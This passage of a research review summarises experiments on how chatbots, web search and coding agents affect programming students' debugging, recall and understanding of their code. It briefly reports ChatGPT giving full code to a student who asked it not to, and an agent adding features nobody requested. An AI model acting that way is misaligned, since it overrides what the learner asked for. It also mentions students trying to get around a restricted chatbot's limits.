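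Twenty of the 21 finished within the 35-minute limit, but the recordings showed that about half the students had struggled. One asked ChatGPT for instructions "but not the full answer". ChatGPT returned six steps followed by complete code. The student, who had just described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", read the first step, scrolled down and copied the code. The final version passed every test, but while trying to adapt the program, the student had asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?"

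Another student misread the task and wrote a program that counted odd and even numbers. The student pasted the code and the expected results into ChatGPT and asked why they didn't match. ChatGPT correctly pointed out that the program never set its counters to zero at the start, but fixing this left the program solving the wrong problem. The student noticed the mistake only after rereading the assignment, and then fixed it in less than three minutes.

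In interviews afterwards, Prather and colleagues found that the students who struggled tended to overestimate how well they had done. One student failed to fix a misplaced bracket, copied the structure of ChatGPT's solution, and later said that it had "helped me validate my initial problem solving".

The tools of that time were weaker, and the experiment had no group without AI. Before such tools existed, a study of 31 students doing the same exercise found people misreading the task and clinging to bad solutions. AI may therefore have hidden some of the later students' difficulties without causing them. The researchers judged those students' overconfidence by comparing what they said with the recordings, rather than by testing them without AI.

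### Clearer messages and the repairs that follow

A learner who asks a chatbot what an error message means still does most of the steps of debugging. In several experiments, the error message itself included this kind of help, because an AI model had rewritten or explained it. Learners still had to fix the error themselves, so these experiments are closer to lookup than to error fixing.

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 people recruited online to repair one short Python program each, in at most three attempts. All had some Python experience, and the researchers put 38 of them in a lower-skill group. Participants saw Python's own error message, a short rewrite with a hint about the repair, or a longer explanation of the likely cause. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the rewrites and explanations.

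| Message | Lower-skill group: repaired | Higher-skill group: repaired | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 46% | 68% | 21 of 35 |
| Short AI rewrite | 54% | 82% | 25 of 35 |
| Longer AI explanation | 42% | 90% | 24 of 33 |

People found the short rewrites clearer and less tiring, but the differences in how often they fixed the programs were not statistically significant. Those differences could still be real, because the margin of error for comparing two groups of this size is about 22 percentage points either way. The rewrites may also have helped more with some faults than others. In one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Three of the nine people who saw that message fixed the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite that identified the right line. These numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that a message helps most when it shows the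 reader where the fault is.

Moraru and colleagues suggest that even with a clear error message, the learner must still connect it to what the program is doing, work out what the program should do, and change the code correctly. Santos and Becker (2024) found something similar in an older experiment, in which 106 first-year students were asked to repair six faulty C programs. Explanations from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, led to faster repairs than the standard messages on only one of the six. Explanations written by people did better than both.

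A much larger trial was more favourable to AI. Wang, Mitchell and Piech (2024), in *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, randomly varied the error messages in a free online course with 8,762 students from 146 countries. Messages written by one of OpenAI's GPT models were the most helpful type tested, and students who saw them needed fewer further attempts to clear an error. The benefit did not differ significantly between students of different backgrounds. With so many students, the trial could detect improvements too small to show up in an experiment with 103.

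Fixing errors faster with a chatbot doesn't necessarily make a learner better at debugging. To find out whether the help teaches anything, researchers have to take it away and test how well learners debug without it.

In *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (2025), Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues tested GPT-4 error explanations with 257 introductory programming students at a large European university. The course had 14 modules of C# exercises. In the first half of each module, a randomly chosen half of the students could read a GPT-4 explanation whenever their code wouldn't compile (translate into a form the computer can run). In the second half, all students got only the standard error messages.

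While the explanations were available, students who had them scored about three points higher out of 100. They also did less "wheel spinning", which the researchers defined as submitting an exercise seven or more times without solving it. It happened on a share of exercises about 2.5 percentage points lower. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested eight measures, so either could be due to chance.

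When the explanations stopped, the two groups did about equally well. Students had apparently learned nothing from the explanations that carried over to the next exercises, but they hadn't become noticeably worse at working without them either. Zhou and colleagues measured success on whole exercises, so they may have missed a small change in debugging skill.

### When an error has little to teach

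The best argument for letting a chatbot fix errors is that many of them waste a beginner's time. Two thirds of the attempts at the first problem in the Hamburg experiment failed to compile, so the students never found out whether their idea was right. In Prather and colleagues' study, a student accidentally deleted the "if" from "else if". The compiler, the program that translates the code, reported a missing semicolon, which didn't help. ChatGPT didn't help either when the student pasted in only that message, but it found the fault once it had the code.

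Beginners learn little about programming by hunting for a missing word when the error message is misleading. They could spend that time on loops or functions, and those who lose many hours this way may decide that programming is not for them. The drop in wheel spinning gives this argument some support, though students who give up on an exercise don't necessarily quit the course.

The argument for letting a chatbot fix errors is weaker when the error comes from a wrong idea about how programs work. A learner who leaves out a bracket usually knows that it belongs there, but one who tries to average typed input without converting it from text may believe that Python does the conversion automatically. The crash is a chance to correct that belief. Experienced programmers can often tell a slip from a misconception at a glance and give the chatbot only the slips. Beginners often can't, because they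 would have to diagnose the error first.

Zhou and colleagues wanted the hints in their trial to guide students without correcting their code, but one sample hint was to add the missing semicolon at the end of a specific line. For a slip like this, explaining the error is almost the same as fixing it. For the text that should have been numbers, though, a chatbot can explain the message and leave most of the work to the learner.

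### Does help with errors make people give up sooner?

Debugging takes patience because a beginner's first guess about a fault is often wrong. Even help with trivial errors might do harm if it makes people less willing to struggle with the next one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief AI help has this effect. Their three randomized trials, with 1,222 participants recruited online, used fractions and reading comprehension tasks, not programming.

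One group worked through a set of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the correct answers, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The other group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
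|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had just used AI solved fewer problems in all three trials. The first trial probably exaggerates the gap because it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second trial addressed this with a pretest, and the effect shrank to a Cohen's d of 0.20. The evidence on persistence is less consistent, because the second trial's difference in how often people skipped problems could easily be due to chance.

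Skipping is also a rough measure of persistence. Participants got the same payment however many problems they solved, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. A student whose assignment is due tomorrow has more reason to keep going. Some participants may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. Liu and colleagues tested people right after about ten minutes of help, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use.

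How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61 percent said they mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so it is less likely that the weaker participants were the ones who asked for answers. But, as in the Trio trial, participants chose how to use the AI.

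The C# course provides more direct and more reassuring evidence about programming. After the explanations stopped, students who had received them solved about 1.6 percentage points more of the exercises than the others, with a margin of error of about three points. That range excludes a loss as large as the six to 17 points in Liu and colleagues' trials. But these students had received explanations and written their own repairs, so they resembled the people who asked GPT-5 for hints. A learner who pastes in an error and gets back a corrected program is more like the majority who asked it for answers.

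## Is looking things up in a chatbot like looking them up on the web?

Programmers relied on the web for help long before chatbots existed. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, a 2026 paper, cites a study by Brandt and co-workers which found that programmers used the web to learn something when they needed it, to clarify what they partly knew, and to remind themselves of what they had forgotten. A chatbot can do all of this, often faster. If people learn less from a chatbot, the most likely reason is that they have less to do between asking the question and changing the code.

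### Other people's problems

Suppose the averaging function has crashed on an empty list, and the learner types the error message into a search engine with no AI features. The results might include a page of Python documentation, a tutorial on handling errors, and a forum thread about a program that calculates batting averages and crashes on players who have never batted. The learner has to notice that a player who has never batted is like an empty list, choose between the forum's solution and the tutorial's, and adapt the chosen one to their own function, which is hard to do without some idea of what that function does.

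A learner who pastes the function into a chatbot gets one answer, which uses the learner's own variable names and usually includes a corrected function. The learner doesn't have to choose between several answers or adapt one to their own code.

Some of the effort of searching the web is wasted because many results are irrelevant or out of date. But *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* argues that opening and comparing pages also gives students a basis for judging what they read. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) point out that AI answers show links to sources less prominently than search results do, or not at all, which makes the answers harder to check. Programmers can also check an answer by running the code, but this exposes only some mistakes.

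As in Prather and colleagues' study, a student who uses a chatbot to look something up can also get the whole solution in one reply. A student in *Observing Without Doing* (2025) asked the chatbot to teach them without giving the answer, but got the complete code anyway and switched from solving the problem to making sense of a solution. A web search can also turn up a complete solution if someone has posted the answer to a common exercise, but most pages solve a slightly different problem.

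Several experiments have compared chatbots and the web by the work people produce with them, which does not show what people learned. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review, describes one with 44 participants that compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. ChatGPT gave better results on algorithms and libraries, Stack Overflow did on debugging, and the time taken did not differ significantly.

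### The New South Wales experiment

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports an experiment that did test this. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues at the University of New South Wales recruited 59 computer science students who were taking their first university programming course or had recently finished it. Most were new to programming, and nearly all had at most a year's experience with C, the language used in the tasks.

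The students had 30 minutes to complete three C functions of increasing difficulty, which automatic tests then marked. Half of the screen showed the task, and the other half showed either ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 or Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, balancing the groups by gender. They later excluded one student who never used ChatGPT and three who didn't reach the last task.

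Afterwards the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code. In the first, they had to recall a line they had submitted. The rest covered general programming concepts and details of the solutions, such as how the code handled unusual inputs. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The students answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

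| Measure | ChatGPT (29 students) | Google (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code felt to be one's own | 45% | 81% |
| Accurately recalled a line, straight afterwards | 14 | 22 |
| Accurately recalled a line, 48 hours later | 13 | 17 |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

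The ChatGPT group wrote better programs than the Google group but remembered less about them. The 12-point gap on the first quiz has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way and is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.7. The quiz measured memory as much as comprehension, and a person can have either without the other. Still, seven of the ChatGPT users could not recall any part of a line minutes after submitting their code, compared with one of the Google users.

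### Learning less or forgetting more

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, reported that the ChatGPT users "retained far less knowledge". They had apparently learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten more. If they had learned as much as the Google users and then forgotten it, the two groups would have scored about the same on the first quiz. The gap was already 12 points on that quiz, taken within minutes of the session, and it was 13 points two days later. The ChatGPT group lost two points in that time and the Google group lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

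However, the experiment was not a sensitive test of forgetting. Answering a question from memory strengthens the memory, and everyone had already answered the same ten questions. Some questions also covered general concepts that students may have known for months. Both groups forgot so little that a difference in how fast they forgot would have been hard to detect. A quiz several weeks later, with new questions, might reveal a difference.

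The ChatGPT users may have learned less because they spent less time on the code. Both groups spent about four minutes on the first task, but on the third the Google users averaged 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT users 5.9. Three ChatGPT users finished the third task in under a minute. Bergh and colleagues could not separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of thinking less deeply. Time probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the Trio trial the two groups worked for about the same time and the AI group still learned less.

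### What the students did with ChatGPT and Google

Both groups were allowed to copy anything from the assessment, including the full instructions, into ChatGPT or Google. Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the task or the starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The experiment therefore compared Google with a mixture of delegation and something close to error fixing, so it provides very little evidence about lookup.

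One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, ChatGPT contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The student was excluded from the analysis because they never reached the third task.

Bergh and colleagues did not compare the quiz scores of those who pasted in the task with those who wrote their own code. If the 14 who wrote their own code had matched the Google group's 53 percent, the other 15 would have needed to average about 30 percent for the whole group to average 41 percent. That is low but believable, given how badly people who delegated did in the Trio trial. So delegation could account for the entire gap, but both kinds of use may have done some harm.

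The Google group was also an imperfect example of lookup. Its members didn't have to search, and half later described themselves as the sole developer of their code, with no acknowledgement for Google. A few typed in questions as if Google were a chatbot and found little of use. Two of these ran out of time before the third task. To some extent, then, the experiment compared students who had ChatGPT with students who worked alone.

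### Summaries and links outside programming

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) came closer to isolating lookup. In seven experiments, 10,462 participants researched everyday topics, and most then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad and Yun argue that people who read an AI summary develop shallower knowledge because they no longer have to find and combine sources themselves.

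*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. The ChatGPT users might have found worse information, so in the second experiment 1,979 people each typed one query and received the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on living more healthily, compared Google's ordinary links with its AI Overview, so that both groups used a Google product.

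People who read AI summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned less, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person. Adding links to the AI answers didn't remove the difference. In an experiment with about 800 people that used a version of ChatGPT with links, only about one in four clicked any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

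The experiments are large, and the second is particularly useful because both groups had the same facts. But Melumad and Yun inferred depth of knowledge from people's own reports and the advice they wrote, not from a test with right and wrong answers. Participants may have written short advice because they learned little or because they didn't feel like writing more, and their pay didn't depend on its quality. People who read the same summary may also write similar advice because they remember its wording.

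Test scores differed less in another experiment. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared about 120 people in four groups, one of which used Google and another ChatGPT. On three assessments, the ChatGPT group averaged 82.6, 67.9 and 41.2 points, and the Google group averaged 79.1, 66.6 and 41.5. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points, but there is no sign of a large one.

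### Trying the problem before searching

What learners do before they look something up may matter as much as where they look. *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (Giebl, 2023) describes an experiment on this that Giebl and her colleagues first published in 2021. The participants were 240 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. None had taken a programming course, and 148 had never seen any code. The other 92 had seen some in a course such as statistics.

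The students first read short lessons on variables, `if` statements and loops in a simplified form of Python, with examples about one student's grade. They then had to sort a whole class into groups by exam grade, which required lists, a topic the lessons hadn't covered. Half the students had to attempt the task for at least four minutes before they could search, and then had six minutes with what they found. The other half could search almost immediately and had the full ten minutes.

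The search page simulated Google and led everyone to the same forum post, which showed how to use lists to sort drivers' speeds into warnings, tickets and arrests. After a ten-minute break, everyone took a test of 29 multiple-choice questions on applying the concepts to new problems.

None of the students who tried first had solved the task before searching. They still averaged 56 percent on the test, compared with 50 percent for those who searched at once, despite having less time to read the answer. Guessing would score about 33 percent. The benefit was clear among students who had seen some code before, who scored 64 percent if they tried first and 55 percent if they didn't. Among complete beginners, the scores were 48 and 46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment can't show that the two kinds of student differ in how much they benefit, but it makes sense that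 trying first helps more when a learner knows enough to make a reasonable attempt.

Giebl suggests that a failed attempt makes people recall what they have just studied and read the answer more attentively. Students with some exposure to code also did better on the earlier lessons if they tried before searching, which fits the idea that trying made them practise that material. Few people seem to choose to try first. In her later experiments with trivia questions, 81 percent of participants said they tended to search immediately.

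No one in the programming experiment used a chatbot, so the results show the value of trying first, not of searching the web. The forum post solved a problem about speeding drivers, so students had to work out how to apply it to exam grades. A chatbot given the same task would probably have returned the finished grading program. Trying first might still help a learner understand that program, but the experiment didn't test this.

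### Lookup itself or unrestricted access?

For programming, the evidence is mainly against unrestricted chatbot access. In both the New South Wales experiment and the Trio trial, the chatbot would write the whole solution on request, and many participants had it do so. In the Trio trial, participants who asked only conceptual questions scored 65 percent, close to the average of those without AI, though they had chosen to work that way.

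Melumad and Yun's results are the best reason to suspect that chatbot lookup itself reduces learning. They may not fully apply to programming, because someone who reads a summary about gardening can stop there, while a learner who asks a chatbot what `len` returns for an empty list still has to write the function, run it and fix any errors. That work may make up for some of what the learner misses by not comparing web pages. None of these experiments compared a chatbot that only answered programmers' questions with a search engine, so chatbot lookup may still reduce learning modestly.

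## What do students know about a program that an AI agent wrote for them?

Balepur and colleagues gave half of their 54 computer science students a coding agent that wrote the program into their files. The other half had a chatbot that helped them write the program themselves but would not write whole solutions. This is the closest any experiment has come so far to comparing delegation with lookup.

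### An agent and a restricted chatbot

The students came from two American universities, and most were studying for a master's degree or a doctorate. They had 5.4 years of coding experience on average and had used AI for coding for about 16 months. They were not beginners, so the results may not apply to a CS1 class.

The students had to build "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column. The page also had to show whose turn it was and announce the result. Students had 50 minutes and could try the game in a live preview as they worked. They needed HTML for the contents of the page, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the rules of the game.

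The agent and the chatbot both used GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files and summarised its changes, and the student could accept or reject them. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code. It answered questions about syntax and gave generic snippets of at most five lines, although its written instructions set the limit at three. It would explain an error message, but it refused to debug pasted code or write any part of the game.

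Students used the chatbot mostly for lookup. About 43 percent of their prompts asked about syntax, and another 19 percent asked how to structure the program or break down a step. Five students wrote prompts to try to get around the chatbot's restrictions.

Few chatbots are this limited. The students worked in an adapted version of a browser-based editor that Balepur, Chen and colleagues built for studies like this one (*VibeJam*, 2026). The editor's usual chat mode can read the user's files, but Balepur and colleagues removed that access so that students in the chatbot group would have to write their own code. They decided against a group with no AI because participants often use AI even when told not to, as many did in the pilots of the Trio trial.

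The experiment therefore compares students who had an agent write the code with students who wrote it themselves with some help. It doesn't show that chatbots in general protect understanding, because an ordinary chatbot would have written the whole game on request.

### Questions about the students' own code

After submitting the game, students answered 12 unannounced questions about their code, which they could no longer see except for the snippets in the questions. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, adapted the questions to each student's program.

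Every game needed a function that displays the board, such as this one:

```javascript
function renderBoard() {
  for (let i = 0; i < 25; i++) {
    const row = Math.floor(i / 5);
    const col = i % 5;
    cells[i].textContent = board[row][col];
  }
}
```

The program stores the board as five rows of five, but the page has a single list of 25 squares. For square 7, the function calculates row 1 and column 2, counting from 0, and displays the symbol stored there.

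Half of the questions tested recall. In some, students picked out the names that appeared in their code from a list that might include `renderBoard` along with `resetBoard`, which the program didn't contain. In others, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose the one from their own program. For the function above, the alternative might loop through the five rows and the five squares in each row.

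The other half tested reasoning about a snippet that the student could see. For a purpose question, a student might have to say what `renderBoard` is mainly for. The right answer is that it updates the display to match the current state of the game, and a wrong answer might be that it saves the game for later. For a change question, a student might have to say what would happen if the loop stopped at 20 instead of 25. The function would then never reach the bottom row, so no symbol would appear when a player clicked there.

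| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67 percent and chatbot users about 84 percent. The loss was larger in the Trio trial, where the four people who delegated everything averaged 39 percent, but the two quizzes tested different things.

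The gap was widest when students had to pick out their own code from two snippets. Guessing would average 50 percent, and agent users did little better. But both snippets worked equally well, and a student could understand the game thoroughly without remembering which version it used. The purpose questions are better evidence that agent users understood less, because students could see the code and only had to say what it was for.

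Agent users did as well as chatbot users on the change questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The first explanation doesn't fit the scores well, because chatbot users found these the hardest of the four types. Perhaps anyone who can follow a loop can work out the effect of a change, even in unfamiliar code. The experiment could also have missed a real difference, since the margin of error on this comparison is about 17 percentage points either way.

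Agent users also had longer programs to remember. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because agent users had completed more of the game. Balepur and colleagues checked that the questions were equally accurate for both groups, and found that the quality of a student's game barely predicted their comprehension score. But a longer program is harder to remember, so part of the gap in recall may come from the amount of code rather than from who wrote it.

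The agent also made differences in skill harder to see. Before the task, all students took a quiz on the three web languages. In the chatbot group, students with higher quiz scores built better games. In the agent group, quiz scores did not predict the quality of the games, because nearly all of them were good. But in both groups, students with higher scores understood their code better. A teacher who marked only the finished games would have struggled to tell strong students from weak ones in the agent group, but a few questions about the code would have helped.

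### Adding features without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games. They had to let a player win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols red and blue, and add a reset button. Everyone now used the restricted chatbot. Only 16 percent said afterwards that they had expected a task like this.

Agent users scored about four percentage points higher, with a margin of error of 20 points either way, so there was no clear difference. This is surprising given how much less they knew about their code, but they had started with better games. Students couldn't colour symbols if their game couldn't place them, and they automatically failed six of the 12 marking rules if it lacked the code to place symbols or to detect a win.

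Balepur and colleagues therefore adjusted for how well each student had done on the first task. This reversed the result, so that agent users did worse than chatbot users whose first games were equally good. A further analysis split the original four-point advantage into a gain of about 18 points from better starting games, a loss of about 20 from weaker comprehension, and a remaining gain of about six that could easily be due to chance.

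Agent users plausibly had better code but were worse at working with it. The adjustment can't prove this, because random assignment made the groups comparable only at the start. A chatbot user who finished with a nearly perfect game had written most of it and was probably a strong programmer, but an agent user with an equally good game could have had any level of skill. Matching students on the quality of their games therefore tends to compare strong programmers with average ones, which makes the agent look worse than it is. The adjustment also included scores on the earlier quiz, but its 12 questions measure skill only roughly.

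The 20 points attributed to comprehension have a similar problem. Strong programmers tend to understand their code and to be good at extending it, so the two scores would be correlated even if understanding their own code didn't help them extend it.

The unadjusted result is more useful to a student who has to choose a tool now and extend the program by hand later. It shows no clear advantage for either choice, although the margin of error is wide enough to allow a large one. The adjusted result instead compares two students who have equally good programs, only one of whom wrote their own.

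### Pasted requirements and unread edits

The 27 agent users didn't all work the same way. Balepur and colleagues sorted the users' 152 prompts by type and recorded how the users handled the agent's edits.

| What students did at least once | Students | Average comprehension score | Average score on earlier quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | | | |
| Pasted in the task requirements | 25 | 65% | 67% |
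| Rewrote requirements in terms of code | 9 | 74% | 68% |
| Reported a fault and asked for a fix | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Asked for an explanation of the project | 6 | 64% | 69% |
| **Reviewing** | | | |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Accepted all edits with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted edits one file at a time | 7 | 78% | 71% |

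Students pasted in a requirement, or something very close to it, in 79 percent of prompts. Nearly everyone did this at least once, so the average for that row is almost the average for the whole group. The nine who sometimes rewrote a requirement in technical terms, such as by naming the HTML tag that should display the result, understood their code better. They had scored about the same as the others on the earlier quiz, so knowing more about web programming probably doesn't explain the difference. But students have to know the code fairly well to write such a prompt, so they may have written these prompts because they already understood their code better.

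Asking for explanations didn't seem to help. This appears to conflict with the Trio trial, where the two people who questioned the AI about its code afterwards scored highest, but the requests may have been different. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a student who began by asking the agent to explain the whole project, probably before it contained much of a game.

The seven students who accepted edits one file at a time scored 16 points higher than the six who let the next prompt accept them. These groups are small, and the careful reviewers had also scored 11 points higher on the earlier quiz. They still scored below the chatbot group's average of 84 percent. Careful review may reduce the loss of understanding, but these results don't suggest that it eliminates the loss.

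The code itself may also have affected how well students understood it. Agent users whose JavaScript was shorter and had a smaller share of comments understood it better. The result for comments is unexpected, because comments are plain-language notes that explain code to human readers. Balepur and colleagues suggest that comments can distract people. However, several students said that comments, clear function names and a tidy structure had made their program easier to extend. One of them said comments showed where to add a new feature, but the rest of the code was hard to understand without having reviewed it.

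This is weak evidence against comments, because the analysis covered only 27 programs and did not vary comments independently of everything else. When an agent adds features that the student didn't request, as happened with one student, the program has more code, more comments and more for the student to learn.

### Why students preferred the agent anyway

The agent users knew they understood less. Compared with the chatbot users, they found their tool more helpful but rated their understanding of their own code lower. Across both groups, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions about it. The struggling CS1 students whom Prather and colleagues observed were much worse at judging their own work, perhaps because they had far less experience.

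Students still preferred an agent to the chatbot. When Balepur and colleagues asked the chatbot group how they would like to work in future, the students rated an agent 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot 2.7, and the option to switch between the two 4.1.

Speed and ease were the main reasons. One student wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Some students saw no need to check the agent's edits because they could see in the preview that the game worked. Another rarely reviewed edits despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A few students valued the chatbot, including one who said it helped them remember how to use the code later.

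This preference made sense in this experiment. Students received course credit for taking part, their instructions asked only for a working game, and they didn't know that anyone would question them about it. A student who expects to explain the code to a teacher might read more of it and lose less understanding than these students did, much as warning people about the test protected their memory in the experiments by Grinschgl and co-workers.

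### How often do people read an agent's code?

Balepur and colleagues recorded which edits students accepted, but that doesn't show whether the students read the code. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) used screen recordings to check this. The title refers to "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025 for building software by describing it to an AI without paying attention to the code.

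The participants were 11 Oregon State University students with software development experience. Each did two 20-minute sessions, one with GitHub Copilot Chat, which suggested changes for them to apply, and one with the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor. They worked once on a project of their own and once on an unfamiliar web application. Cursor used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by default, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, although participants could choose another.

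The researchers divided each session into cycles, each covering what a student checked between one prompt and the next.

| Share of cycles in which students | Agent | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in their own project | 29% | 73% |
| Read code in the unfamiliar application | 34% | 62% |
| Looked at the running app, both projects | 83% | 47% |

Students using the agent most often went straight from the prompt to the app without reading either the code or the agent's account of its changes. When using chat, they usually read the reply and then the code. They asked how the code worked in nearly a quarter of their chat prompts, compared with 6 percent of their agent prompts in the unfamiliar application and none in their own projects.

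Part of this difference follows from the design of the tools. Someone who has to put a suggested change into a file must at least look at the file, while an agent user doesn't have to open it. Schutz and colleagues also asked participants to let the agent make the changes. Still, the result suggests how the gap in comprehension could arise, because agent users can judge a program by its behaviour without looking at its code. In zic-zac-zoe, running the program would be enough to notice a missing symbol but not to recognise the loop that draws the board.

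Schutz and colleagues did not test comprehension, and students can read code without understanding it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on how developers communicate with coding agents, points out that time spent viewing code doesn't show why someone looked at it or whether they understood it. A student who reads the code in only a third of cycles may also be reading it in the cycles that matter most.

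Schutz and colleagues used a headset to record the electrical activity of participants' brains, and concluded that mental effort was higher with the agent than with chat. People usually report the opposite. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's chat assistant with its agent in an experiment with 24 developers working on existing software. The agent cut the time taken by 62 percent and self-reported workload by 57 percent, but did not significantly improve the code's correctness.

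People can misjudge their own effort, but the brain recordings are too weak to settle the question. The headset was less precise than laboratory equipment, and only three people had usable recordings for one of the four combinations of tool and project. Schutz and colleagues also did not test whether the differences they described could be due to chance. The two studies agree more closely on behaviour, since Appelt and Glauben also saw developers move from active collaboration to passive supervision.

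### Who succeeds when the AI writes all the code?

When an agent writes the program, people still have to decide what to ask for, and some do this much better than others. Knowledge of programming may therefore matter for deciding what to ask for as well as for understanding the result.

In a small trial of the VibeJam platform, for example, 13 computer science undergraduates used an agent to build 22 browser games. Their games scored higher for enjoyment, creativity and style than games the agent built alone, even when the agent got seven further prompts based on its own ideas for improvement. However, two of the platform's developers scored the games, and their scores often differed.

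Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested which skills predict how well students can build programs by prompting an AI. They recruited 100 university students in Zurich who had completed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming. The students tried out small web applications, such as a meal planner, and then had to recreate or extend them by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The students could see the resulting app but not its code.

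Students also took a 12-question computer science test, wrote a short essay explaining a technical concept, and took a test of general reasoning. Success at building the apps correlated with computer science scores (0.39) and essay grades (0.29). Together, these two measures accounted for about a fifth of the variation in success.

General ability could have produced these correlations, because people who reason well may do better at everything. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for reasoning scores, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but remained clear. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance. Still, students who wrote better essays tended to write clearer prompts, and students with clearer prompts tended to produce better apps.

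Nobody in the study could read the code, so if knowledge of computer science helped at all, it must have helped in some other way. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that studying computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts and to describe what a program should do. The study measured each participant once and included no teaching, so it can't show that a programming course would make someone better at delegating to an AI agent.

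Students who said they used language models more often tended to build worse apps (a correlation of −0.26) and write worse essays (−0.28), but they did neither better nor worse on the computer science test. Heavy use may weaken people's writing, or weaker writers may use AI more often.

These results seem to conflict with those of Balepur and colleagues, whose agent users built good games regardless of their prior skill. This is probably because those students could paste in a complete list of requirements. Thorgeirsson and colleagues gave no written description, to prevent this kind of copying, so their students had to work out what the app did and put it into words. Many programming assignments come with a full written specification, and students can delegate those successfully with very little knowledge of programming.

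## Is code built with a chatbot understood like one's own or like a stranger's?

The students who used an agent to build zic-zac-zoe knew less about their code than students who had written their own. But many students struggled to explain their own code even before chatbots existed.

### Students' own code before chatbots

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) studied an open online JavaScript course for working adults in Finland. The course ran in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The 125 students who agreed to take part ranged from people who had never programmed to people who had worked in software for years. After submitting a program, students answered two or three short questions about it in their own words.

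For the first exercise, participants wrote a function that takes a musical note and a number, such as "G" and 4, and returns "G4". All but four of the 82 people who answered the questions could name the function's two parameters (the inputs it expects), but 28 percent couldn't explain the difference between returning a value and printing it.

About a third of the students got at least one of the three questions wrong. Having a working program made little difference, since 27 of the 72 students whose function passed every test still got a question wrong. The second exercise was a countdown for three rockets, with one loop inside another. Slightly under a third of the 68 people who answered its questions got at least one wrong. Several said their inner loop printed "Lift off!", although that line was outside the loop. The third exercise, a piano keyboard on a web page, was harder. Only 33 people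 answered its questions, and about half of them got at least one wrong.

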